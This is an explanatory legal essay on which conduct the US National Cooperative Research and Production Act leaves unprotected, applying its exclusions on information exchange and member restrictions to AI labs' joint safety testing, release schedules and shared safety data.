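# Conduct the National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not protect, and the antitrust exposure of notified ventures

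## What the Act protects, and what losing its protection means

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ("the Act") is a United States statute that eases antitrust law for companies that research, test or produce things together. Congress passed it in 1984 and amended it in 1993 and 2004, and it is in sections 4301 to 4306 of title 15 of the US Code. Courts must judge a joint venture that meets the Act's definition under a lenient test. If the venture has also notified the government, members who lose an antitrust suit owe single instead of triple damages. Members can still be liable for antitrust violations. Congress also listed eight kinds of activity that get none of these benefits, even inside a genuine research venture. Several of them are close to two terms that AI companies might want in a safety agreement. A release term fixes, delays or conditions a member's offer of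 a model to customers, and a pause term obliges members to stop training, developing or deploying models when a stated condition is met.

### Ordinary antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute on which US antitrust law is based, prohibits every contract, combination and conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section to forbid only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement between independent companies. A deal between a parent and its subsidiary generally does not count, according to The Legal 500's *United States Competition Litigation*, a guide for lawyers. Section 1 also does not apply when a company decides alone to hold back a product, because it has made no agreement.

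The plaintiff then has to show that the agreement is unreasonable. For a few kinds of agreement between competitors, mainly fixing prices and dividing territories, courts apply the per se rule, under which the agreement is illegal without proof of harm and the defendants may not offer a justification. The Supreme Court has reasoned that such agreements are so often harmful, and so rarely justified, that it is not worth holding a trial on the effects of each one. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Christopher Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, a law journal comment, quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's classic list of factors, which includes the condition of the business before and after the restraint and the restraint's history and purpose. Courts start with the market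 and the defendants' power in it, so two small firms usually face little risk, while a group that holds most of a market needs a much stronger justification.

Partners in a joint project usually make side promises too. Partners in a laboratory, for example, may promise to keep its results secret or not to run a rival project later. Lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason, even where the same promise standing alone would be illegal per se.

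The leading case for research ventures before the Act was *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak*, a 1979 federal appeals court decision. Kodak made cameras and film but no flash devices. In 1967 Sylvania brought it a new flash that needed no battery, and Kodak agreed to develop it jointly on condition that Sylvania tell no other camera maker about it. Kodak later got the same promise from General Electric. Berkey, a rival camera maker, sued. As Wright recounts, the court declined to condemn joint development agreements per se, because they can benefit competition. It looked at the size and market shares of the partners, whether either would have done the work alone, and how reasonably the side restraints related to the venture's purposes. Although the secrecy agreements were ancillary to joint development, the court found enough evidence for a jury to hold them illegal, since General Electric had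 kept a desirable product off the market for two years, with no technical reason, because the delay suited Kodak.

A government case from the 1960s also concerned delay. The big American carmakers were jointly researching devices to control air pollution, and the government alleged that they were using the programme to slow the work down. They had a motive, since the devices would raise their costs without increasing sales. In 1969 the carmakers accepted a court order that barred them from conspiring to delay or obstruct the development and installation of the devices.

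Several kinds of plaintiff can bring such cases. The Justice Department can sue for an injunction or prosecute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can proceed against unfair methods of competition under section 5 of the FTC Act. State attorneys general can sue for damages on behalf of their residents (a parens patriae suit) and enforce their states' own antitrust laws. Anyone whose business or property is harmed by a violation can sue under section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914 and recover three times the loss plus attorney's fees. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Manual* also lists the United States as a possible damages plaintiff.

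### Why Congress acted

Congress passed the Act mainly out of concern that triple damages discouraged joint research. In the early 1980s American companies were losing world market share in electronics and other technical fields, and members of Congress noted with some envy that Japanese law let competitors do research together. An assistant secretary of commerce told the Senate that no company lawyer would let a chief executive risk triple damages and criminal sanctions on a pooled research project. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a Texas research consortium with more than twenty corporate shareholders, had received a letter from a plaintiffs' law firm threatening suit, and its founders said that other companies hesitated to join.

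There was little evidence beyond that. Wright points out that no court had ever held joint research and development itself to be an antitrust violation, and that Justice Department officials could not name a venture that antitrust law had prevented. Congress passed the Act without a dissenting vote in either house. The conference report, in which the two houses reconciled their bills, called clarifying the antitrust analysis of joint research a "pre-eminent purpose" of the legislation. That description fits the Act's adoption of the rule of reason, which courts were mostly applying already, but not its cut from triple to single damages, which Wright notes was new law.

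Congress first passed the Act as the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, which covered only research. One of its three exclusions ruled out nearly every agreement about members' production or marketing. In the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, Congress found that companies may have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to cooperative innovation, and it extended the Act to joint production. It also raised the number of exclusions to eight, splitting the production-and-marketing exclusion in two and adding four more, presumably because companies that run a factory together have more occasion to coordinate their sales and output than companies that share a laboratory.

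The 2004 amendment concerned nonprofit organisations that write technical standards. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003), discussed at length a boiler-parts maker's suit against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The plaintiff alleged that two subcommittee officers had manipulated an interpretation of the society's safety code to keep the plaintiff's device out of the market. A jury awarded $3.3 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the society's liability. Congress responded with the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* (2004), which gave standards organisations much the same benefits as joint ventures but did not extend those benefits to the companies that take part in them. A company therefore cannot avoid the limits on joint ventures by moving the same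 agreement into a standards committee, because its own conduct there remains subject to whatever law applied before. A separate title of the same public law raised the maximum criminal penalties under the Sherman Act to $100 million for a corporation and ten years in prison for an individual.

### Three benefits and their conditions

The Act's first protection is the rule of reason, which applies without any filing. Section 4302 bars courts from treating as illegal per se what a person does in making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture. This applies in any action under the federal antitrust laws or similar state laws. The court must consider the effects on competition in the relevant markets, which under the present text of the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* include markets for research and development as well as for products and services. Where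 appropriate, the court also takes account of capacity in the rest of the world, which helps American defendants with strong foreign rivals.

Detrebling, which replaces triple damages with actual damages, interest and costs, requires a filing. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a member must send the Justice Department and the FTC a notification that names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives. Section 4303 then limits damages only for conduct within the scope of the notification. The Justice Department says in its staff guidance, *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, that the rule of reason and the fee provisions apply automatically, but the limit on damages depends on an adequate notification. The House Judiciary Committee stressed in 2003 that disclosure brings no "certification" of legality and that both the government and private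 plaintiffs can still sue.

Section 4304, which covers costs and attorney's fees, also applies without any filing. In an ordinary antitrust suit, a winning plaintiff recovers its fees from the defendant, while a winning defendant pays its own. The Act keeps the rule for plaintiffs but also awards costs and fees to a defendant who substantially prevails if the claim, or the way the plaintiff litigated it, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. The court can reduce either award to punish the winner's own misconduct in the litigation. This is the smallest of the benefits, because a plaintiff who brings a respectable case and loses owes the venture nothing under this section.

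### The definition and its eight exclusions

All three benefits depend on the words "joint venture". Section 4301(a)(6) defines a joint venture as a group of activities by two or more persons for any of a list of purposes. Those purposes are:

- theoretical analysis, experiment or systematic study;
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques;
- carrying findings into experimental use, including prototypes;
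- producing a product, process or service, and testing connected with that production;
- collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information.

Members may combine these purposes, run joint facilities, keep the work proprietary, and patent and license the results. The definition of a joint venture excludes any activity specified in section 4301(b). Some paragraphs of 4301(b) exclude an activity only if it goes further than the venture reasonably requires. Others contain no such test, so the activities they cover remain outside the Act even if the members prove they were necessary.

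| Paragraph of 4301(b) | Activity outside the definition | Is there a "reasonably required" test? |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Exchange among competitors of information on costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution | Yes. The exchange stays protected if the venture's purpose reasonably requires the information |
| (2) | Agreements or other conduct restricting, requiring or involving a member's marketing, distribution or provision of any product, process or service | No. There are fixed exceptions for distributing the venture's own output among its members and for licensing or transferring intellectual property it developed (for ventures from before the 1993 amendments, marketing its proprietary information) |
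| (3) | Restricting or requiring the sale, licensing or sharing of things the venture did not develop or produce, or a member's participation in other research and development | Yes, but a narrow one. The restriction must be reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of members' proprietary information or of the venture's results |
| (4) | Allocating a market with a competitor | No |
| (5) | Exchange among competitors of information on production other than the venture's own | Yes, on the same terms as (1) |
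| (6) | Agreements or other conduct restricting, requiring or involving production other than the venture's own | No |
| (7) | Using existing facilities for the venture's production | No. There is a fixed exception for production of a new product or technology |
| (8) | Restricting or requiring a member's participation in any other activity, alone or with others, outside the reach of (2), (3) and (6) | Yes. The restriction must be reasonably required to carry out the venture's purpose |

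The Act's list of excluded conduct for joint ventures does not name price fixing, though the separate list Congress wrote for standards bodies in 2004 does. Even so, an agreement on what members charge is almost certainly an agreement involving their marketing, which paragraph (2) excludes. Wright, citing the 1984 conference report, also counts price fixing and territorial restrictions among the conduct Congress meant to leave unprotected.

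### Whether one excluded clause spoils the venture

If one clause of a research agreement falls under paragraph (2), the Act could mean either that the whole arrangement stops being a joint venture or that only that clause loses protection.

The wording supports the narrower loss. Congress defined a venture as a "group of activities" and then excluded "any activity" on the list from that group, rather than providing that a group engaging in such an activity is no venture. The exclusions also make sense only if the venture survives them. Paragraph (8), for instance, concerns restrictions on a person "who is a party to such venture", a phrase that would make little sense if the restriction had already dissolved the venture. Sections 4302 and 4303 likewise attach their benefits to conduct. The legislative history supports the same reading. Wright cites a floor statement by Representative Peter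 Rodino for the point that the exclusions deny the Act's protection to restraints ancillary to a legitimate research venture. If such restraints put the whole venture outside the Act, there would have been no need to discuss them separately.

Putting an excluded promise into the venture's contract cannot be enough to protect it, because most of the exclusions expressly cover entering into an agreement. A defendant might argue that section 4302 protects everything in the contract because it covers "performing a contract to carry out a joint venture", but that reading is too broad.

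The word "purpose" limits the clause-by-clause reading. If the members came together mainly to carry out the excluded activity, the Act may not protect any of the venture. Before the Act covered joint production, the conference report took that view of a venture whose sole purpose was to prepare a product for the commercial market. Similarly, two competitors who agree to divide the country and share a small testing bench for the sake of appearances have made an agreement to divide markets, not a testing venture with one bad clause. The reading is also limited in practice, because a buyer's loss may come partly from the protected research and partly from the excluded promise. A court would then have to separate the two before deciding which damages rule applies to each.

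### What happens to the excluded clause

Conduct outside the Act's definition is not illegal for that reason alone. Wright, citing the conference report, writes that Congress intended courts to judge such conduct solely under existing antitrust principles, and he adds that it may still get the rule of reason under the older case law. Courts would therefore judge the clause under the law of *Berkey*, and may find it illegal per se or accept it as an ancillary restraint and apply the rule of reason.

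In a hypothetical case, two makers of industrial pumps jointly develop a seal that resists a corrosive chemical, and they notify the venture. Their agreement bars either from selling a pump with the new seal for six months, because a sale would make the design public before they have filed for patents. It also bars them from discounting their existing pumps during those six months. Both clauses are excluded conduct because they restrict members' sales, none of the fixed exceptions fits, and paragraph (2) has no "reasonably required" test. The joint work on the seal remains protected.

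The ban on discounts is price fixing. A court would very likely hold it illegal per se, because it covers pumps that the two companies already made and sold separately, and they do not need it to develop a seal. Putting the ban in a research agreement would not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Timken Roller Bearing v. United States* (1951) that companies cannot justify an agreement to suppress competition by labelling the project a joint venture. The six-month delay has a decent chance of surviving. It applies only to the product that the partners developed together and plausibly helps protect it, so a court could treat it as ancillary and ask how much of the pump market the two companies control, whether the patent applications really take six months, and what customers lose in the meantime.

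Even then, the ancillary restraints doctrine restores only the rule of reason, not the other protections that exclusion took away. Section 4303 limits damages for conduct within a notification filed "for a joint venture". An excluded activity is by definition not part of a joint venture, so describing the delay in the notification should not bring it under the limit. If the pump makers lose on the delay, they would owe their customers triple damages, as they would for the ban on discounts.

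Companies in that position also have less official guidance than they once did. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. When it announced the request, the Justice Department acknowledged that new kinds of joint venture and alliance had led more companies to ask how antitrust law treats them.

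## Exchanging price, cost, marketing and production information

Two of the eight exclusions cover exchanges of information among competitors. Paragraph (1) covers information "relating to" commercial matters such as prices, costs and marketing, and paragraph (5) covers information "relating to" production outside the venture. Neither applies if the venture's purpose reasonably requires the exchange. Most safety information that AI companies would want to share is technical and falls outside both paragraphs. A few items, especially release dates, are difficult because a testing programme may need them but a rival could also use them to compete less hard.

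### Which exchanges the paragraphs reach

Congress did not define "competitor". In ordinary antitrust usage, the word covers companies that sell substitutes for each other's products, and often companies likely to start doing so. A cloud company that rents computers to an AI developer is the developer's supplier, but if it also sells access to its own models, it is a competitor too. Companies can also compete in research before they have anything to sell, and section 4302 lists research markets among those a court must consider. A laboratory without a commercial product should probably assume that it counts as a competitor.

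A testing firm that builds no models does not compete with the labs it tests. But sending information through such a firm does not avoid the Act's exclusions if the firm passes it on to the other labs. Agri Stats, the data company in the main current case, sold no meat, but the government still treated its reports as an exchange among meat companies.

The Supreme Court has read "relating to" broadly in other statutes. *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) concerned a law that stopped states from regulating matters relating to airline fares. The Court held that the law covered a state's advertising guidelines because they had a connection with fares. It has since warned that the phrase has no natural stopping point if read literally. On any sensible reading, the number of chips a lab needs to serve a model relates to costs, because a rival that knows the price of chips can calculate the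 cost. An account of how someone tricked a model into giving weapons advice does not relate to costs, sales or marketing, even if a safer model would sell better.

Paragraph (5) is harder to apply to AI because one training run can be both a scientific experiment and the manufacture of a product. Congress cannot have meant to exclude all production information, since section 4301(a)(6) lists the exchange of "research or production information" among a venture's permitted purposes. The natural reading is that members may exchange such information when they need it for their joint work.

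### "Reasonably required"

Congress has changed this phrase once. The original text, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-462* (1984), excluded commercial information "not reasonably required to conduct the research and development" that was the venture's purpose. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-42* (1993) replaced the reference to research with "carry out", since a venture's purpose could now be production. It also inserted the words "if such information". The old sentence left it unclear whether the exchange, the information or even the product had to be necessary, but under the present wording it is the information. Members therefore have to justify each kind of data they exchange, even if they exchange it during a legitimate project. Paragraph (5) was new in 1993, and the version in U.S. Congress' *S. 574*, a Senate bill of that year, already had the same test.

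Neither text explains how much need is enough. "Reasonably" suggests that the venture need not be impossible without the information, while "required" means the information must be more than useful. The 1984 conference report helps somewhat by explaining that the definition was meant to exclude most conduct that could spill over into members' decisions on the price or output of goods sold outside the venture. A court that gave weight to this purpose would ask whether less revealing information, such as a range instead of an exact figure, would have been enough.

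Members might try to pass the test by stating the venture's purpose so broadly that any exchange would be required to carry it out. That should fail for commercial information, because the permitted purposes include exchanging research and production information but not prices or sales figures. The tactic is more plausible under paragraph (5), where exchanging production information can itself be a purpose. Even there, a court would probably ask what research or joint production the exchange was for, because otherwise the paragraph would exclude nothing.

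### When an exchange fails the test

An exchange that fails the test is subject to ordinary antitrust law. The venture loses less than it would for most other excluded conduct, because courts usually judge an information exchange standing alone under the rule of reason anyway. It mainly loses detrebling, which limits plaintiffs to actual rather than treble damages.

The Supreme Court took some time to settle on that approach. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the defendants made about 90 per cent of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. When a rival asked, a defendant would disclose the last price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and it expected the same in return. The Court found a violation even though the defendants had not agreed on prices and new firms kept entering the business. There were fairly few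 large sellers, the boxes were interchangeable and buyers chose on price, so a seller that learned a rival's quote tended to match it when it might otherwise have gone lower. Some lawyers took the decision to mean that exchanging prices was illegal per se.

The Supreme Court ended that reading in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). Plasterboard manufacturers had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers. They argued that they needed the calls to comply with a price discrimination statute, which lets a seller match a competitor's lower price. The Court rejected this as a general excuse for the calls, so a good reason for an exchange does not necessarily make it lawful. But the Court also said that exchanges of price data are not per se violations, because they can make a market more efficient, and that the structure of the industry and the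 nature of the information matter most.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee alleged that fourteen oil companies regularly compared what they paid managerial, professional and technical staff, and used the results to hold pay down. A lower court dismissed the suit, but a federal appeals court revived it because an exchange of information can itself be the unlawful agreement, even without an agreement to set salaries. The appeals court considered whether the market was prone to coordination, and whether the data was current, specific to identifiable companies and hidden from the public. The companies' meetings to discuss the figures also counted against them.

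An exchange can also be evidence of a price-fixing agreement. If several labs tell each other their planned prices in spring and all raise them by the same amount in June, a customer will argue that they agreed on the increase. If a court accepts that, the per se rule applies to the price agreement. Even if the exchange had passed the "reasonably required" test, the Act would not help the labs much, because it does not stop a plaintiff from using a protected conversation to prove an unprotected agreement.

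### The lost safe harbours and the Agri Stats case

In policy statements for health care, the Justice Department and the FTC had said that they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. Lawyers in other industries relied on the same numbers as a rule of thumb. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Department officials argued that modern software can draw useful conclusions from data that once seemed too old or too general to matter. The withdrawal did not change the case law, but it removed the only fixed numbers companies could use for planning.

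In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, and six states later joined. The company collected prices, costs, output and profit margins directly from the accounts of chicken, pork and turkey processors, audited them and sold the results back in reports that usually named the participants. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes how a processor could learn, for example, that it ranked fifth out of six on price for a particular cut, and how much more it would earn at the national average. Grocers and restaurants wanted the reports, but Agri Stats refused to sell to them.

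The government's economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports marked as low as to cut one marked as high. After accounting for other influences on prices, the economist estimated that when processors stopped taking part, prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent for pork and 13.6 per cent for turkey. These are one side's estimates, and no trial tested them. In February 2026 the judge refused to decide the case without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties settled in May, a week and a half before the trial was due.

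Under the settlement, Agri Stats must end its sales reports. It may still report most production, cost and labour data as industry averages, with names and rankings removed, and must also offer most of its reports to buyers. A critic quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* thought the government could have won and had failed to confront the risk of collusion from such exchanges. The Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) opened a 60-day public comment period on 5 June. The court must find that the settlement is in the public interest before it enters a final judgment, but an interim order has required Agri Stats to follow the terms since May.

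Private suits have also continued, and companies that supply data to an exchange can end up paying to settle them. Chicken consumers reached their own settlement with Agri Stats, which also ends the reporting of competitor-specific prices. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that they asked for final approval in August 2026. PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) reports that a judge in the turkey litigation gave final approval in November to settlements worth about $90 million involving six producers.

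### An example: splitting the bill for a joint test

Suppose three AI developers agree to test each other's models for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Testing one model takes 10,000 runs of a million tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). The model's owner charges customers $10 per million tokens, so the tests would cost $100,000 at its public price. The owner's own cost is $4 per million, or $40,000, and it offers to charge the other developers only that amount.

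The owner's offer to charge the venture at cost is generous but a bad idea, because it would show the other two developers that the owner could cut its price by 60 per cent before losing money on each token. A rival considering a price cut would then know how far the owner could match it, and might decide against cutting. Paragraph (1) covers the figure because it relates to costs. The venture needs some way to divide the bill, but it could use the public price, so it is hard to argue that it requires the owner's private figure. Having an accountant report only the $40,000 total would not help, since everyone knows how many tokens the tests used and could work out the cost per token.

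If the owner sent the figure anyway, the Act would still cover the joint testing. A court would judge the exchange of costs under cases like *Todd*, and the facts would count against the developers because the market has few sellers and the figure is current, identifies the company and is unavailable to its customers. The developers might still win, because one cost figure may have had no effect on anyone's prices. But a customer who proved that the exchange had cost it $2 million could recover three times that amount, $6 million, even if the venture had filed a notification.

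### What AI labs might share

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists safety tests, incidents, alignment methods and evaluation metrics among the things labs could usefully exchange. The table sorts these, along with some items that are more commercial, for a venture that tests models and studies their failures. "Protected" means only that the exchange stays within the Act's definition. A court could still find the exchange unreasonable.

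| Item | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test results for released models | Protected | Research information about how a model behaves, with no direct link to price or output |
| Jailbreak methods and fixes | Protected | Technical, and the venture exists to study them |
| Incident reports | Protected if technical | Lost revenue and the names of affected customers should come out first |
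| Methods of safety training | Protected in most cases | They may describe how a member makes its product, but research on safety training plainly requires them |
| Test results for unreleased models | Doubtful | The findings are research, but they also show what a rival will soon sell |
| Computing power used in a past training run | Doubtful | It relates to production and cost. A study of how dangerous abilities grow with computing power may require it |
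| Planned release dates | Doubtful | They relate to marketing and distribution, but a test schedule may need some version of them |
| Planned training runs and data centre capacity | Excluded in most cases | They reveal future output, and tests rarely need them |
| Cost of serving a model to customers | Excluded in most cases | It relates to costs, and a public price can usually replace it |
| Customer names | Excluded in most cases | They relate to sales. The identity of an account behind an attack is a possible exception |
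| Sales and profit figures | Excluded | They relate directly to sales and profitability, and safety research has no need of them |
| Planned price changes | Excluded | No safety test requires them, and they are the most dangerous evidence in a price-fixing case |

Whether members need a piece of information can depend on the venture's purpose. Computing power is the clearest example. Members studying whether models get better at deceiving their testers as they grow need to know the size of each model's training run, while members collecting jailbreaks do not. Those who need the information could still report past runs in broad bands and leave out what they paid for the chips.

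Even purely technical exchanges can do some harm to competition. The Justice Department notes that companies have less reason to invest in a better method if rivals can quickly copy it. This argument is weaker for safety methods, which are shared largely so that others will adopt them quickly, but a lab that sells safety as an advantage might well invest less in it.

Companies may have a second legal route for sharing information about attacks on models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law when companies make them for cybersecurity purposes. Some jailbreaks may fit that description. Felstead sees some merit in interpreting the Act to cover safety research more generally, but thinks an express exemption would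 be wiser. The Act is also temporary and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, so companies would have to check that it is in force.

### Release dates and test schedules

A planned release date is sensitive even when nobody agrees to change it, because a lab that knows its main rival will not launch anything before May can take its time or keep its present price until then. An agreement on when to release falls under the stricter paragraph (2).

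Testers need to know when a model will be available and when results must be ready to be useful. They do not usually need the launch date, and the other labs need it even less. A member could tell an independent test manager that its model will be available from 3 March and that it wants results by 24 March. The manager could then tell each of the other members only its own slot.

Even then, if labs normally launch about a month after testing, anyone who sees the calendar can guess the launch date. The manager could reduce this problem by testing in fixed periods, such as one each quarter, so that a booking reveals little about any particular launch. Labs that test each other's models directly cannot hide the timing this way, because the tester learns it by doing the work. They could instead test after launch, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 joint exercise, which covered only public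 models. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason for this. Testing after launch is worse for safety, because customers already have the model when the testers find a fault.

Once a lab has announced a date publicly, repeating it gives the other members almost no new information, but private hints that the date may slip are still sensitive.

### Safeguards and their limits

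The usual first step is to put an independent intermediary between the companies. It can receive the raw data, remove what the other companies do not need and keep a record of what it passes on. The intermediary helps only if it withholds information, and it can also make matters worse, as Agri Stats shows. The Justice Department argues that an exchange is riskier when competitors trust the data, and an outsider's audit gives them reason to trust it.

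Aggregation means reporting averages or totals in place of each company's figure. In the Agri Stats settlement, statistics that reflect at least half of sales in a sector must include at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70 per cent of the data. These thresholds resolve one company's case and create no safe harbour for others. They would also conceal little in an industry with few leading firms. With two participants, either can work out the other's figure from the average, and with three, each can work out the sum of the other two. Averages are also no use to engineers who need to know which model failed and how.

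Delay has a similar drawback. The settlement requires data to be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old where it reflects production decisions. The department warns that information several months old can still be current if, for example, contracts come up for renewal only once a year. A 90-day-old cost figure for an AI model may well be out of date, while a plan for a data centre would not be. Jailbreaks have little commercial value to a competitor, but waiting 90 days to report one would give attackers that long to use it.

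Companies can also restrict who sees the information. In 1985 the Justice Department cleared a $6 million research venture among makers of centrifugal pumps. An independent contractor ran the work, and the members of its supervisory board had no responsibility for pricing or marketing and kept records of every meeting and telephone call. AI labs could copy much of this. But the people best able to understand a dangerous test result may also help decide when the model is ready to launch, and they cannot forget what they have read.

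Publishing the information is often the best protection, because customers then have what competitors have. When the Justice Department announced the settlement, it said it is a red flag when companies consider information too sensitive for the market but share it with their closest competitors. Labs have a good reason not to publish an unfixed jailbreak, since doing so would help attackers. They would find it harder to explain why customers should not see a general safety score.

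### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The largest known arrangement of this kind belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 28 March 2025 it announced what it called a first-of-its-kind agreement among its members to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances unique to frontier AI. Sharing is voluntary, and as Felstead points out, very little is public about how it works.

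On that description, most of the exchange would fall outside paragraphs (1) and (5). Threats and vulnerabilities are technical matters, like the jailbreaks and incident reports in the table. "Capability advances" need more care, because a member that reports a new capability in an unreleased model also reveals information about its next product. Whether that causes a problem depends on how much detail members share, how early they share it and which employees receive it. None of this is public.

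## Restrictions on members' own products, production and research

Companies that do research together often want promises from each other as well as information. A member may want its partners to stay out of rival projects, license patents they already own, or keep certain engineers away from a competing product. Paragraphs (3), (6) and (8) of section 4301(b) cover these promises, and paragraph (7) covers a venture's use of existing factories. Some clauses can keep the Act's protection if members give an acceptable reason, but the acceptable reasons differ by paragraph. Safety is not an acceptable reason under paragraphs (3) and (6), which matter most to AI companies.

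### Why Congress distrusted such clauses

Companies can use a joint venture to reduce the total amount of research they do. If five companies are competing to develop a better battery, each has reason to hurry, because the winner will take customers from the rest. If all five join one venture and promise to do no battery research elsewhere, none can take customers from the others by finishing first, and a wrong choice of chemistry sets back the whole industry. Wright, drawing on the 1984 conference report, treats this loss of competing research as the main danger of joint research. The conference report set no maximum size for a venture, but suggested that one was unlikely to be too large if four or five others of equal size could still form. A ban on outside research makes a large venture more dangerous, because without the ban its members could still run their own projects.

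Members can also agree to keep products off the market. If one member already owns a cheap alternative to the product under development, its partners gain when it stops selling or licensing that alternative. Customers are less likely to notice this kind of agreement than a price increase, because they seldom know about products that were never launched. Wright describes agreements to slow innovation as highly anticompetitive and hard to detect, and notes that consumers may not feel the effects for a long time.

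Lawyers who draft research agreements see the same clauses differently. Kobak (1997), in *Technology Ventures, Current Problems and the Limited Utility of Joint Venture Guidelines*, told the FTC that companies with strong technology prefer to hoard it. They collaborate only when they need something a partner has, and then negotiate hard over what the partner may do with their secrets and how far it may compete with them. Kobak thought an agreement without such limits would be more suspicious than one with them. In a sham venture, he added, the technology usually turns out to be trivial or non-existent. His argument convincingly supports limits on the use of a partner's secrets, but is much less convincing for a promise to stop all other research in a field. Congress made roughly this distinction in paragraph (3).

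### Paragraph (3): outside inventions and outside research

Paragraph (3) has two parts. Part (A) excludes agreements that restrict or require the sale, licensing or sharing of inventions, products or services that did not come from the venture. Part (B) excludes agreements that restrict or require a member's participation in other research and development. Because both parts cover requirements as well as restrictions, an agreement that requires sharing can fall outside the Act, as can one that forbids it.

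A clause falls outside paragraph (3) only if it is "reasonably required to prevent misappropriation" of proprietary information that a member contributed, or of the venture's results. Congress did not define misappropriation. In trade secret law, the term broadly covers obtaining a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without permission, and a court would probably adopt that meaning. Members who rely on this exception therefore have to identify specific information and explain how someone might take or misuse it.

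A safety reason alone does not meet that test. Suppose several AI developers agree not to run experiments that teach models to copy themselves onto other computers, because such an experiment could go wrong. The agreement falls outside the Act because it restricts members' other research for a reason other than preventing theft. This is true even if every expert agrees that the danger is real and that only a ban would remove it. The members could still defend the ban under ordinary antitrust law, but safety is a difficult defence there too. Wright notes that in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected public health and safety.

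The same rule can sometimes both improve safety and prevent theft. A venture that collects methods for making models dangerous could require members to keep the collection on isolated computers, and could bar anyone without clearance from using it in other research. Those rules prevent misappropriation of the results, so they should qualify even if the members cared mostly about safety. The test depends on what a restriction is needed to prevent, not on the members' motives. A rule that went further than the risk of theft required would not qualify.

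A federal regulation reproduced in PocketLaw's *Activities not permitted for joint ventures* prohibits ventures from imposing these restrictions, in nearly the same words as the Act and with the same exception. The Act is less strict, since it allows a venture to include the restrictions but doesn't protect them.

### Paragraphs (6) and (7): production

The U.S. Congress extended the Act to joint production but did not intend to let companies that share one factory manage each other's separate factories. Paragraph (6) therefore excludes from the Act's protection any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" production, except production by the venture itself.

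Two carmakers that build a battery plant together may decide how many batteries the plant will make. If they also agree to close their old battery lines, paragraph (6) excludes that promise from the Act's protection. The exclusion applies even if the new plant would lose money while the old lines kept running, because paragraph (6) has no "reasonably required" test. It also covers a clause that makes an outside supplier cut its output, because it lacks the words "any person who is a party", which limit paragraph (2), on marketing, to what members sell or provide.

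A literal reading of "otherwise involving" would be too broad. The Act's definition of a joint venture lets members license their results, and a licence to manufacture something involves production outside the venture. Congress is unlikely to have granted that permission in one subsection and removed it in the next. A court should probably apply paragraph (6) to clauses that control what or how much a company makes, but not to a licence that only allows it to make something. A licence that capped the number of units would still be excluded.

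Paragraph (7) covers the venture's own production and excludes the use of existing facilities unless that use "involves the production of a new product or technology". Two steelmakers that put their old mills under joint management add no steel to the market and have less reason to compete. If they build a new mill, or convert an old one to make a new alloy, customers get something they did not have before. The exclusion fits the purpose of the 1993 amendments. In *Statement on Joint Production Venture Legislation*, Clinton (1993) welcomed them as a way for companies to pool resources in "new joint production ventures".

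### Paragraph (8): everything else

Paragraph (8) excludes agreements that restrict or require a member's participation in any other activity, alone or with others, unless this is reasonably required to carry out the venture's purpose. This exception is much broader than the one in paragraph (3). If the purpose is safety research, members can argue that the restriction is reasonably required for that research, without having to show any risk of theft.

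Members might reasonably need to promise, for example, not to hire away the dozen researchers assigned to a joint project, since losing half of them midway could stop the work. A five-year ban on hiring anyone from a partner's research staff would be hard to justify on that ground. The Justice Department has brought criminal cases over agreements not to hire, so a clause that falls outside the Act could expose members to prosecution.

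Paragraph (8) is ambiguous because the words "that is not reasonably required" come directly after "activity", which could mean that the activity must be necessary, rather than the restriction on it. On that reading, the Act would not protect the short hiring ban, because a venture never requires taking a partner's staff. A court is more likely to ask whether the restriction is necessary, because the same phrase in paragraph (3) clearly describes the agreement or conduct.

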